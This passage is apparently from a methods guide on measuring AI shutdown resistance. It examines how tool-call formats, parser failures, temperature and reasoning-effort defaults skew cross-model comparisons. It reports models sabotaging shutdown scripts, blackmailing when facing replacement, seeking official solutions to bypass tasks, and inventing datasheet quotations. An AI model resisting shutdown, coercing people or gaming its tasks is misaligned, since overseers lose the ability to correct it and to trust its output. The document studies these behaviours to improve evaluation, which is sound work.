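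GPT-5 nano seems to have done badly on the simple tasks because of how they were scored. It solved easy maths problems without calling a function, which the benchmark counts as a failure. As in the shutdown tests, a sensible action scored badly because the scoring rule was written for a different one. The comparison reported whichever mode gave each model the better result. This is fair if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, but the published scores do not all come from the same interface.

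*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to compare native JSON calls with Python code that calls the tools. Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of 14 models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family improved by 10.6%. A model family therefore doesn't necessarily perform best with the native format, even if its developer trained it on that format.

A success rate doesn't show whether the format changed how well a model acted or whether it acted at all. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) separated the two effects in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They gave models questions about molecules, each worded in five ways, and a tool that returned the right answer. In a plain-text loop, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B called the tool in 84% to 90% of episodes on average, but the rate depended on the wording. For Qwen, it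 differed by 43 percentage points between the best and worst wording. With native calls, all three models used the tool every time, whatever the wording.

Even with the native interface, how often a model called tools depended on the prompt's wording on some tasks. On questions about financial tables, where the tools returned only intermediate values, Mistral's rate of native calls ranged from 28% to 90% depending on the wording. The wordings that discouraged calls differed from model to model.

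This matters for the maths quiz because a model complies there by making a tool call. A format that makes a model family less likely to make tool calls would lower its compliance rate under Google DeepMind's strict rule. It would also lower the family's sabotage rate under a rule that counts only interference, because a model can't interfere without issuing a command.

Even a careful comparison of formats changes more than the syntax. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) used the same tool descriptions, role descriptions, user inputs and grading for native calls and a natural-language alternative, but still had to use different system prompts. Prompt wording strongly affects shutdown results, so different system prompts make it hard to attribute a difference in those results to the format alone.

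### Refusals, blackmail and shutdown

The experiments above measure whether a model completes its task. A second group measures whether it refuses harmful requests, which is closer to the subject of a shutdown test. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reported that models refuse requests in text and then carry them out through tool calls, and two later studies examined how this varies between models.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models in stages, from plain conversation to tool use. Telling a model that it was an agent had little consistent effect. Showing it the relevant tools reduced refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt told it to answer in conversation. Refusals fell further when the prompt told it to make the tool call. Between the first and last stages, the share of harmful requests refused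 fell from 94% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94% to 78% for Gemma-4-12B. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, it fell only from 89% to 61%, so a result from one model may not hold for others in its family.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe call when it got a matching request with tools. The rate ranged from 10% for Cohere's Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's rate was low because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. A model could also show a low rate of sabotage in a shutdown test because it rarely calls tools, so testers should report how often each model called any tool.

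Neither study compared native calls with text-parsed commands. Both compared a model that had tools with one that could only converse, and some of the wording changed along with the tools. They show that giving a model tools can weaken its refusals, but a shutdown test always gives the model some way to act. A shell described in plain text could weaken refusals just as much as one declared in a schema.

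The interface also includes the set of replies a model can give. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pairs of situations that were identical except for one fact that made the next action unsafe, and measured how much that fact changed a model's response. It changed the responses of all six models substantially when they were asked to judge the action. It had less effect when they chose what to do next, and the size of the drop varied widely. The effect fell from 73 to 42 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and from 59 to 2 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

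Presenting the moment as a checkpoint, with a decision to make and no follow-up, raised the effect by 8 to 29 points in every model. By analogy, a shutdown harness that pauses for a decision may produce more compliance than one that lets the agent continue, and the gain may be larger for some model families than for others.

A tester can avoid tool formats by sending every model the same text and having a person or program read the reply. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a prominent cross-developer safety test, covered 16 models. Its best-known scenario tests whether a company's AI assistant will resort to blackmail when it faces replacement. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, which documents a version of the test that runs in Inspect, describes a single exchange. A system message sets out the scenario and the model's goals, a user message contains the company's emails,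 and a second model grades the reply. By default, the prompt also mentions a "secret scratchpad" where the model can reason in writing.

In this design, the grader can still recognise what the model meant to do despite a small formatting mistake, and no model family benefits from its native call syntax. But the test records only what a model writes in one reply, and the model has no real command to run or result to respond to. A common text format also doesn't guarantee stable figures. In the Inspect version, with ten runs per setting, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 90% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 30%, compared with 96% and 65% in the original.

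Anthropic later attributed its models' behaviour in these scenarios largely to gaps in their safety training. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat with no agentic tool use. A model may therefore have learned to use a native call format competently without learning to be cautious when using it. Switching to plain text does not necessarily make a model more cautious, since Claude Opus 4's high blackmail rate in the Inspect version came from plain messages.

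The closest thing to a format comparison for shutdown comes from Biyani and colleagues, who adapted the reply format to each of their three interfaces but also changed the tasks. Findings on other behaviour suggest different results for an experiment that changed only the format. If declared tools weaken a model's caution, native calls should produce more sabotage than typed commands. If native calls mainly make a model more likely to act, they should increase both sabotage and the ordinary fetches that count as compliance in the maths quiz. A test that recorded only sabotage could not distinguish these explanations.

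## How can a parser failure be counted as obedience or as sabotage?

When a harness fails to recognise a model's command, nothing runs in the sandbox. Under a sabotage-only rule, the run gets the same score as an obedient one, even if the lost command would have disabled the shutdown. Under a strict compliance rule, which accepts only an immediate fetch of the next problem, the run counts as non-compliance, even if the lost command was that fetch. If a chart then labels all non-compliance "resistance", readers can mistake a formatting error, such as a missing bracket, for sabotage.

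Testers can also use an exclusion rule, dropping runs with a parser failure before calculating any rates. This gives the right rates only if the failures are unrelated to what the model was trying to do.

### Five ways to lose a command

In the maths quiz, the first command after the shutdown notice decides the result. If a model writes that command in full but in a syntax the parser doesn't recognise, the harness treats the reply as ordinary text. The parser can also find a call but fail to read its arguments, perhaps because a quotation mark is missing or a parameter name is wrong.

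The reply can also reach the output limit before the command is complete. This is more likely with models that reason at length, because their reasoning usually counts towards the limit. *AGIBenchmark* tested 15 freely downloadable models on 24 tasks, and raised its output limits before the main experiment because the earlier limits had cut off successful work by models that reason by default.

Output schemas cause a fourth problem. If every reply must fit a fixed JSON structure, constrained decoding can block the token that begins a tool call, and the model then can't call any tools.

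Finally, the reply can be empty. A server fault or a content filter may be the cause, but the model may also have deliberately made no call. Google DeepMind found that Gemini sometimes did this because it treated making no call as the way to accept the shutdown.

The table shows how each rule would treat these failures in the maths quiz if the model got no second chance.

| Failure | Sabotage-only rule | Strict compliance rule | Exclusion rule |
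|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised call syntax | No sabotage | Non-compliance | Often keeps the run, because the reply looks like ordinary text |
| Malformed arguments | No sabotage | Non-compliance | Drops the run, because the parser reports an error |
| Truncated output | No sabotage | Non-compliance | Drops the run if the harness saved the reason the reply ended |
| Schema that blocks the call | No sabotage in any run | Non-compliance in every run | Keeps the run, because the reply fits the schema |
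| Empty reply | No sabotage | Non-compliance | Usually drops the run, even if the model meant to accept |

The kind of failure makes no difference under the first two rules, but it matters a lot for exclusion, because a tester can drop only the failures that the software detects. A run with an undetected failure stays in the total and gets whatever score the underlying rule assigns.

Benchmark labels often mix these causes. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) uses the label "Tool-Skip" whenever a model produces no valid, executed call on a task that needs one, so a model that decided not to use the tool gets the same label as a model whose call was lost. To reduce this problem, Soni left three of 22 models out of the main ranking. Two had written tool-style answers without cleanly executed calls, and the third had produced invalid output because of a fault in its chat template or in the conversion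 of tokens to text.

*AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, which classifies errors from the raw reply before it is parsed. But its category for omitted calls covers any text from which none of its parsers could extract a call, and one of its typical examples is "I cannot help with this request". In a shutdown test, this category could include both refusals and unreadable attempts to interfere.

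*MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents follow required procedures, counts a run as a failure if the model answers in words and calls no tool. Such runs made up 21% of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures on cabin-safety tasks. That percentage can reveal a problem, but someone still has to read the replies to learn whether the model refused, asked a question or tried to call a tool.

### An invented example

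As a hypothetical example, suppose models A and B each try to resist shutdown in 20% of runs and try to comply in the other 80%. The parser drops the decisive command in 2% of A's runs and 30% of B's, at the same rate for each model whether the command would have resisted shutdown or complied.

With sabotage-only scoring, A's rate is 19.6% and B's is 14%, so B looks safer. With strict scoring, A's rate is 21.6% and B's is 44%, so B looks about twice as resistant to shutdown as A. Excluding parser failures gives the correct rate of 20% for both.

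A hypothetical model C also resists in 20% of runs, but the parser loses 50% of its resisting replies and 10% of its compliant ones. Of every 100 runs, 10 resisting and 72 compliant ones remain, so excluding parser failures gives a resistance rate of 10 out of 82, or about 12%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True resistance | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Resisting replies lost | 2% | 30% | 50% |
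| Compliant replies lost | 2% | 30% | 10% |
| Sabotage-only rate | 19.6% | 14% | 10% |
| Strict non-compliance rate | 21.6% | 44% | 28% |
| Rate after exclusion | 20% | 20% | 12.2% |

In general, let *r* be the true rate of resistance, *a* the share of resisting replies that the parser loses, and *b* the share of compliant replies that it loses. The three rates are then:

- sabotage-only: *r*(1 − *a*)
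- strict: 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)
- exclusion: *r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *b*)]

The sabotage-only rate depends on how many resisting replies the parser fails to parse, and the strict rate depends on how many compliant replies it fails to parse. Excluding parser failures gives the true resistance rate, *r*, only when the share of resisting replies that fail to parse, *a*, equals the share of compliant replies that do, *b*.

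There is good reason to expect parser failures to be more common when a model tries to interfere than when it tries to comply. In the maths quiz, a model complies by issuing a short command that it has already used successfully several times. Interfering with a script usually takes a longer command with more punctuation, so the model has more chances to make a formatting mistake. A model that is considering interference may also reason for longer and hit the output limit.

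The parser may instead lose a larger share of compliant replies than of resistant ones if a test requires an unfamiliar message to accept shutdown but only ordinary shell commands to resist it. If the percentages for model C were swapped, excluding the unparsed replies would give 31%.

Small exclusion rates can't distort the results this much, but they vary between models. In one of three sets of tasks, Biyani and colleagues excluded nearly 8% of one model's responses for a formatting fault, and none from some other models.

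### Lost calls in real benchmarks

The most detailed count of parser failures comes from ordinary tasks. *AGIBenchmark* ran Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a small model with 4 billion parameters, through 72 episodes. Sixty-four ended because the model replied with text and no recognised tool call. In 60 of those, the text was itself a tool call, written in an XML-like syntax that the server software, Ollama, did not parse. In the other four, the text contained arguments but no function name.

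A short trial might not have revealed the problem, because 202 of the model's 277 replies contained calls that Ollama parsed normally. A more forgiving parser could have recognised the lost calls as attempts, but it could not always have run them, because many broke off after the function name or the first argument.

The effect on the model's scores is similar to that of a sabotage-only rule in a shutdown test. Nemotron 3 Nano completed none of the 24 tasks but got full marks on the benchmark's process constraints, because those constraints forbid certain actions and a model that does nothing can't break them. On that score alone, it would look exceptionally well behaved.

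Cohere's North Mini Code also ended episodes with text-only replies, but for a different reason. It had 53 such episodes, and none of the replies was an unparsed call. If a shutdown test had put both models in one "no tool call" category, readers could not have told that Nvidia's model had mostly tried to act and Cohere's had not. The fault was not common to all of Nvidia's models, since a larger Nemotron in the same benchmark had at most one text-only ending.

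*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports a different fault. Two engineers at the chipmaker Infineon tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components. A Qwen model passed their accuracy check on every item without making any tool calls. It filled in the right values and invented quotations from datasheets it had never opened.

The cause was a parameter that Ye and Lin had set to make each answer fit a JSON schema. For Anthropic's models, the constraint applied only to the final answer, so they could still use tools. On the server that hosted Qwen, it applied from the first token, so Qwen could not produce the token that begins a tool call. Ye and Lin fixed this by removing the parameter and having the model submit its answer through a tool.

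In a shutdown test, the same setting would let Claude act but prevent Qwen from doing anything. Qwen's sabotage rate would be zero, and so would its compliance rate under the strict rule. Its replies would all be valid JSON, so excluding replies with parsing errors would remove none of them. The comparison would then mostly measure how two servers implement one parameter.

Checks also need to be repeated during a study. Later in this one, a change to Qwen's server made the model repeat a tool-call token until it reached the output limit whenever a tool had a large schema, while the server still reported each request as successful. A test that ran one model family before such a change and another after it would contain a hidden difference in how the two were run.

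The best figures for comparing more developers are older. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) tested models on security puzzles that they had to solve by writing Python code between XML-style tags. The table groups the results by developer and gives the share of runs with a syntax error.

| Developer | Models | Runs with a syntax error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 2.9% to 13.1% |
| Anthropic | 1 | 6.4% |
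| DeepSeek | 1 | 10.7% |
| Meta | 2 | 18.4% to 40.3% |
| Google | 4 | 30.3% to 80.7% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1 | 99.6% |

All of these models are now out of date. The figures probably overstate how often the parser failed to read a command. Dawson and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to malformed tags, but Python also reports faulty code as a "SyntaxError", so the count may include both. It also covers whole runs of up to 100 steps, in which a model could make a mistake and recover. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error in 30.3% of its runs and still solved the second-highest number of puzzles. In a shutdown test that scores only the first reply after the notice, a model has no chance to recover.

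Still, the highest rate for an OpenAI model is less than half the lowest rate for a Google model. If even a fraction of that difference affected the decisive command, it could produce a gap like the one between models A and B.

### Recovering the decision

The harness should save each raw reply before the parser changes it, along with the reason the reply ended and whatever the parser extracted. Testers can't see the raw text of a closed model's native tool calls, which is parsed before it reaches them. They may therefore be able to correct parser failures for some model families but not even count them for others.

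Raw logs also let a tester count attempts as well as effects. The file check in BlueDot's replication, for example, can't detect a command that never ran. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases in one demanding scenario and succeeded in 41%. This difference is only a rough guide to how far the two measures can diverge, because the rates come from different versions of the environment and the failures were not specifically parser failures.

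A tolerant parser accepts several formats and repairs small mistakes, such as a wrong closing tag, but it can also run text that the model never meant as a command. Suppose a model writes out a way to disable the shutdown to explain why it won't do so. A parser that picks up anything resembling code would run it, and the log would show sabotage by a model that had refused. A parser can also be better at repairing one model family's mistakes than another's, particularly if the people who built it tested it mostly on that family.

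The harness can also resend the original request unchanged until a reply parses. If each attempt is an independent draw, this gives the same result as exclusion. Model C would again score about 12%, because its resisting replies are the most likely to be thrown away.

An error message works differently, because the model can see what went wrong. If it rewrites the same command correctly, the harness recovers the original decision and C's rate returns to 20%. But the model may also make a different decision, because it has another turn to consider the shutdown notice and may interpret "command not recognised" as a sign that someone has blocked its interference.

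Retries also give error-prone model families more opportunities to interfere. A model with a 20% chance of choosing to interfere in each answer has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in two independent answers. A tester who counts any attempt in the log would find more resistance in a family simply because its commands failed more often.

The wording of an error message also affects whether a model corrects its call. In a trial run for *AGIBenchmark*, a model repeated the same malformed call several times because two error messages didn't explain how to fix it. The team rewrote them before the main experiment. In a shutdown test, the error message should explain the format without mentioning the shutdown. The report should give separate results for first replies and for replies after a retry.

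*AGIBenchmark* sent no reminder after a text-only reply. The team fixed this rule in advance so that nobody could adjust it after seeing the results. The drawback was that a model that finished its work correctly could still count as incomplete if it wrote a summary instead of calling the tool that ends the task.

When software can't resolve a failure, people can read the reply. Reviewers should not know which model wrote it, since they may expect one developer's models to behave better than another's. Removing the model's name may not be enough, because the call syntax can identify the model family. Someone could first rewrite the commands in a neutral notation, though this takes time and requires a judgement about what each malformed command says. Reviewers should be asked which action the reply contains rather than what the model wanted, which is much harder to judge, and they should be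 allowed to answer "can't tell".

Ye and Lin used a small blind review to check software that classified failures in their logs. An annotator who had not seen the software's labels read 30 runs, declined to judge three and agreed with the software on 24 of the other 27. All three disagreements were problems that the software had missed, out of only six that the annotator found. The sample is tiny, but missing half the problems is a good reason not to rely on automatic labels alone. Ye and Lin also recommend using warning signs in the logs, such as a run with no tool calls, to select runs for a person to review. A person had first found the Qwen fault by reading a log.

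Some replies will still be undetermined. The simplest honest way to handle them is to give them their own category and keep them in the total. The tester can then calculate a range by counting them all as compliant, then all as resistant. *AGIBenchmark* planned similar bounds for episodes that nobody could score, but there were no such episodes.

In the invented example, the range is 19.6% to 21.6% for model A and 14% to 44% for model B. The sabotage-only and strict rules gave these same numbers, but presenting them as ranges avoids implying that either model is safer. However, B's range is too wide to be very useful. Reviewing B's lost replies could narrow it, but with 30% of decisive commands missing, the tester would do better to fix the parser and rerun the test.

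## Do temperature and reasoning-effort defaults change the result?

Reasoning effort can change the result of a shutdown test. In Palisade's 2025 runs, raising it from medium to high more than doubled one model's sabotage rate, though it made no noticeable difference to most of the others. Temperature could matter as much, because it changes the odds of every token the model writes. But nobody seems to have published an experiment that varied only temperature, either in a shutdown test or in a similar test of how agents respond to being stopped or replaced. Defaults for both settings can differ even between two models from the same developer.

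### How temperature changes a rate of resistance

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *z*ᵢ is the token's score and the sum runs over all tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so likely tokens become even likelier. At 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the token with the highest score.

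Suppose a model's whole response to a shutdown notice is a single choice between two tokens, and at temperature 1 it resists 20% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, so the chance of resisting falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%. The table adds a second model, which resists 60% of the time at temperature 1.

| Temperature | First model resists | Second model resists |
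|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 64% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 33% | 55% |

Testers sometimes choose temperature 0 to make results repeatable, though some variation remains. In this example, that would be a bad way to compare models. At temperature 0, a model that resists 45% of the time at temperature 1 would appear to never resist, and one that resists 55% of the time would appear to always resist. A model that resists only 5% of the time would look the same as the one that resists 45% of the time.

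A real agent may choose thousands of tokens before it acts, and each one changes the odds of those that follow, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The direction can also reverse if one kind of behaviour has many possible wordings. For example, a model might begin a resisting reply with only one token, which has a probability of 20%, and a compliant reply with any of eight tokens at 10% each. It would resist 20% of the time at temperature 1, 33% at 0.5 and always at 0, because the resisting token is the most likely one.

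Giving every model the same temperature doesn't make them equally random. If further training doubled all the scores (logits) a model assigns to possible next tokens, it would behave at temperature 1 exactly as it used to at 0.5.

### What happens when the harness leaves the settings out

The table shows the settings that applied to some OpenAI and Anthropic models in late November 2026, based mainly on OpenAI's guide to reasoning models and Anthropic's *Effort*. It also includes three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For these, it lists the effort levels that Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested through a hosting company in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. According to *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026), the strongest open models reason by default.

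| Model | If effort is not set | Effort levels | Can a tester change the temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | no "none" or "minimal" | Probably not |
| GPT-5.6 | medium | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Apparently only at "none" |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 | high | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | medium | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Probably not |
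| DeepSeek V4 Flash | reasoning on | none, low, high, max | Yes, on the tester's own server |
| Kimi K3 | reasoning on | low, high, max | Yes, on the tester's own server |
| GLM-5.2 | reasoning on | none, high, max | Yes, on the tester's own server |

Google's Gemini API has a similar setting called a "thinking level". In a thread on Google's developer forum, *reasoning_effort*, a user reported that Gemini 3 Flash rejected the documented value "minimal" when the request came through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface.

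The temperature column is less certain than the rest. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, return an error if a request contains any temperature other than the default. Anthropic's software kit marks two related sampling settings as unsupported for everything released after Opus 4.6, and temperature is probably unsupported for those models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still seems to accept it, judging by a November note in the *Release notes*.

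OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for parameters can differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. A user-made table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature at its default effort, "none". In another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a user complained that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request omits effort, but GPT-5.5 does not. If these reports are right, testers can change the temperature of these models only with reasoning turned off, so a temperature experiment would change two settings at once. The experiment also could not include newer models that do not offer "none".

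When a test produces an error, the tester at least knows that something is wrong. The coding editor Cursor produced one with Opus 4.7 on Amazon's cloud service. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor confirmed that its software was still sending a temperature that the model no longer accepted.

It is worse when a service silently ignores a setting. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many developers' models, ignores a temperature sent to Opus 4.7. Until 22 June 2026, it also ignored its standard effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Before then, a tester who requested low effort from every model through OpenRouter could have got low effort from the other families but Anthropic's default, usually high, from Claude, and the test code would not have shown the difference.

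Something similar may have happened in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. They left sampling at the developers' defaults, except in one harness, Terminus-2, which uses a temperature of 0.7. Their eight models included Claude Sonnet 5, which came out after Opus 4.6 and so probably doesn't accept that value. If software between the harness and the model removed the temperature setting, only some of the models ran at 0.7 with Terminus-2.

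### Defaults that changed

Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type* gives medium as the default for OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1, except GPT-5 Pro, which ran only at high. It gives "none" as the default for GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.5 the default was medium again. A tester who reran the same code on each new model without setting effort would have tested a reasoning model, then one that did not reason, then a reasoning model again. Any change in how often the models complied with shutdown could have come from the change in default.

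Anthropic's default effort has also changed, from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5. OpenAI added a new top setting, "max", with GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. "Highest effort" may therefore mean a lower setting in a study from that spring than in one from that autumn.

Claude models have a setting separate from effort, which Anthropic calls thinking, that controls whether the model reasons before it answers. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) compared the defaults of several models in July 2026. Three Claude models had a documented default effort of high, but when a request left out both settings, Fable 5 always had thinking on, Sonnet 5 decided whether to think, and Opus 4.8 had thinking off. A report that all three ran at "high, the default" would be accurate but would hide this difference. Opus 5, released later that month, has thinking on by default.

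Moon also sent test requests to check the documentation. GPT-5.6's replies included the effort level in use, so a harness can save it. When a Claude reply contained no thinking, Moon couldn't tell whether thinking was off or the model had decided that an easy question didn't need any.

Another change is that GPT-5.6 can see its reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, as long as the harness supplies it. Earlier OpenAI models could not by default. In a text-parsed harness, each command's output usually starts a new turn. An older model that had concluded it must allow the shutdown could therefore no longer see that conclusion when the notice arrives, while GPT-5.6 still could.

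Omitting a setting may not be equivalent to requesting its default value. Anthropic writes that setting effort to a model's default has exactly the same effect as leaving it out. Moon tested this with Sonnet 5 on 30 competition maths problems, with five calls per problem for each kind of request. Accuracy was almost the same, with 139 correct answers out of 150 when the request asked for high effort and 137 when it left effort out. The explicit requests cost about 15% more on average, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

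This doesn't show that the documentation is wrong. Moon always queued the explicit request before the matching default request, so a short-lived change in the service could have contributed. The median costs were also nearly equal. Testers should still set effort explicitly and save the value with each reply, if only because the default may change before someone repeats the test.

### Why "medium" is not an amount of reasoning

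Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model still decides how much to reason about each problem, and the setting makes it more or less inclined to go on. How that works depends on the developer. Sun and colleagues list several methods:

- OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to respond to effort keywords in the system prompt.
- Qwen3 enforces a limit by interrupting the model's reasoning.
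- DeepSeek trained specialist models with different penalties for length, then trained one model to imitate them.
- Kimi K3's training penalised runs that went over a token budget, which included the text of tool calls.
- Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, trained with a numerical effort value and a cost for every token.

None of these methods defines "medium" by a quantity that another developer would recognise. The label's meaning also changes between models from the same company. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says that Sonnet 5.5's levels differ from Sonnet 5's. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses numbers instead of names. Wei et al. report that raising its effort fourfold, from 25 to 100, produces only about 2.5 times as many output tokens.

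Scores also don't always rise with the effort level. Sun and colleagues varied effort on eight models and four benchmarks. Higher effort usually raised the overall score, but the score at "none" often didn't fit this pattern. On a set of 44 software-repair tasks, Inkling solved 63.6% at "none", 18.2% at low and 65.9% at max. On a set of terminal tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% at "none", 57.3% at low and 75.3% at xhigh.

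Claude's result may have a simple explanation. Anthropic's API has no effort level called "none", so Sun and colleagues turned thinking off instead. If they left the effort level unset, Claude ran at its default of high effort without thinking, which isn't obviously a lower setting than low effort with thinking.

A model that reasons less in each call can need more calls to finish a task. On tasks that it solved at every reasoning-effort level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 model calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and cost 4.58 times as much at "none". A shutdown test that turns reasoning off may therefore also change how many commands the model has issued by the time the shutdown notice arrives.

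Reversals at higher effort levels are weaker evidence. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to xhigh on the terminal tasks, it solved five new ones and failed eight it had solved before. Each task ran only once per level, and Sun and colleagues found in a repeated experiment that such losses occur about as often as expected by chance. Inkling's drop between "none" and low on the repair tasks is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

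### What effort does to safety-related behaviour

Palisade tried high effort because it thought more reasoning might help the models follow the instruction to allow the shutdown. The rate of sabotage barely changed for most of them, but it more than doubled for o4-mini, and Palisade had no good explanation for the increase.

The o4-mini result also depended on the prompt, since the sabotage disappeared even at high effort in the rerun with the scoring-scheme prompt. More reasoning may have given the model more opportunity to act on any conflict in the original prompt. Models from one developer responded differently to the same setting, so a tester can't work out a correction on one model and apply it to the whole family. The runs provide no evidence about effort in Claude or Gemini.

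Evidence from 2026 on other kinds of behaviour is mixed. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss models refused harmful requests more often at higher reasoning effort but still gave some unsafe replies.

Sun and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked for existing solutions to software-repair tasks more often at xhigh reasoning effort than at low. The project's stored history sometimes contained the official solution, and the model read it in 15.9% of tasks at low and 75.0% at xhigh. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to find answers online in 9.1% of tasks at low and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions blocked it.

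This shows that a model can be much more likely to look for a way around a task at higher reasoning effort, although reading a project's history is normal practice for a programmer and isn't the same as disabling a shutdown script against instructions. Palisade's maths quiz also has an obvious workaround. A model that looks for workarounds more often would have more chances to find it, unless the extra reasoning also made the model more likely to allow the shutdown.

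Reasoning effort can also affect a score without changing the model's willingness to stop. At higher effort, all eight models in the study by Sun and colleagues did more checking on the repair tasks once the official solutions were gone. In the maths quiz, checking might mean reading the shutdown script before fetching the next problem. Raising effort could therefore raise non-compliance under the strict rule without changing the sabotage-only rate.

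Anthropic says Claude tends to make fewer tool calls at lower effort and to combine several operations into one. In the maths quiz, this raises the risk that Claude will trigger the shutdown before reading the warning. Anthropic also recommends high effort on Haiku 5.5 for strict instruction following, but says Opus 4.7 sticks more closely to the user's request at lower effort. Changing the effort level in a shutdown test could therefore affect the two models in opposite ways.

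According to Anthropic, Claude may skip thinking at any effort level when a request only asks it to process tool results, as the request carrying the shutdown warning does. The model might then reason at length about the arithmetic and not at all about the shutdown. To find out whether effort matters, testers should record how much the model reasoned after the warning, where the API allows it, as well as the total for the run.

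High reasoning effort also requires a higher output limit. Otherwise, more replies will come back empty, and a scoring rule that counts only sabotage will make the model look better behaved. OpenAI suggests starting with at least 25,000 tokens reserved for reasoning and output.

### Ways to match effort between developers

Models set to the same reasoning-effort label don't necessarily do the same amount of reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 have no "medium" setting. Running every model at "medium" or "high" is still the quickest way to match settings and the easiest to describe in a report.

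Matching the number of reasoning tokens is closer to what most people mean by equal reasoning. The tester would do practice runs and choose effort levels at which the models use similar numbers on average. However, model families divide text into tokens differently, and individual runs can differ greatly from the average. In Moon's experiment, Sonnet 5's five answers to the same problem at high effort ranged in cost from less than a tenth of a cent to 39 cents.

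A company with a fixed budget may prefer to match models by cost. At their default effort in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra cost an average of 2.3 cents per maths problem, Sonnet 5 7.0 cents and Fable 5 21.6 cents, and all three answered more than 90% correctly. To equalise their costs, a tester would have to raise Terra's effort or lower Fable's. Prices also reflect commercial decisions unrelated to how a model reasons, and a price cut would change the match.

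Matching models on task success makes sense if the worry is that one model resists shutdown more just because it is more capable. The tester would run the task without a shutdown notice and pick reasoning-effort levels at which the models do equally well. Palisade's maths problems are too easy for this, since a good model will probably solve them at any level.

On the harder terminal tasks in the study by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.4% at low effort. Claude Sonnet 5's closest score was 75.3%, both at xhigh effort and with thinking off. Either setting would satisfy the rule, but the two could behave very differently in a shutdown test.

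The last option is to accept each developer's default, which suits a company that wants to know how a product will behave when nobody adjusts it. But this doesn't equalise the settings across models, and each result applies only to the model tested, on the date of the test.

For claims about the models themselves, running each one at several reasoning-effort levels is better than comparing them at a single matched level. Suppose one model sabotages the shutdown in 10% of runs at medium effort and 22% at high, while a rival stays at 15%. If levels are matched by label, the first model looks safer at medium and less safe at high, so neither ranking deserves much confidence. If the first model had a lower sabotage rate than its rival at every level both could run, the choice of effort would be unlikely to explain the gap.

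## Why do identical API requests give different answers, and how many runs are enough?

Two identical requests can get different answers because the software usually draws tokens at random and because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic depend on what else the server is processing. The second request may also reach a different machine or an updated model. Repeating a test averages out the random draws and most of the rounding, but it can't correct for an update between the tests of two developers' models. A hundred runs per model can reveal a large difference between models, but a model that never sabotages the shutdown in 100 runs could still have a true sabotage rate of about 3%.

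### Random draws and rounding

At any temperature above 0, the software picks tokens with a pseudo-random number generator. Starting the generator from the same number, called a seed, produces the same draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary between runs, explains that a seed reproduces a reply only if the model, its full input and the arithmetic also stay the same. On a commercial service, a seed usually can't keep the arithmetic the same.

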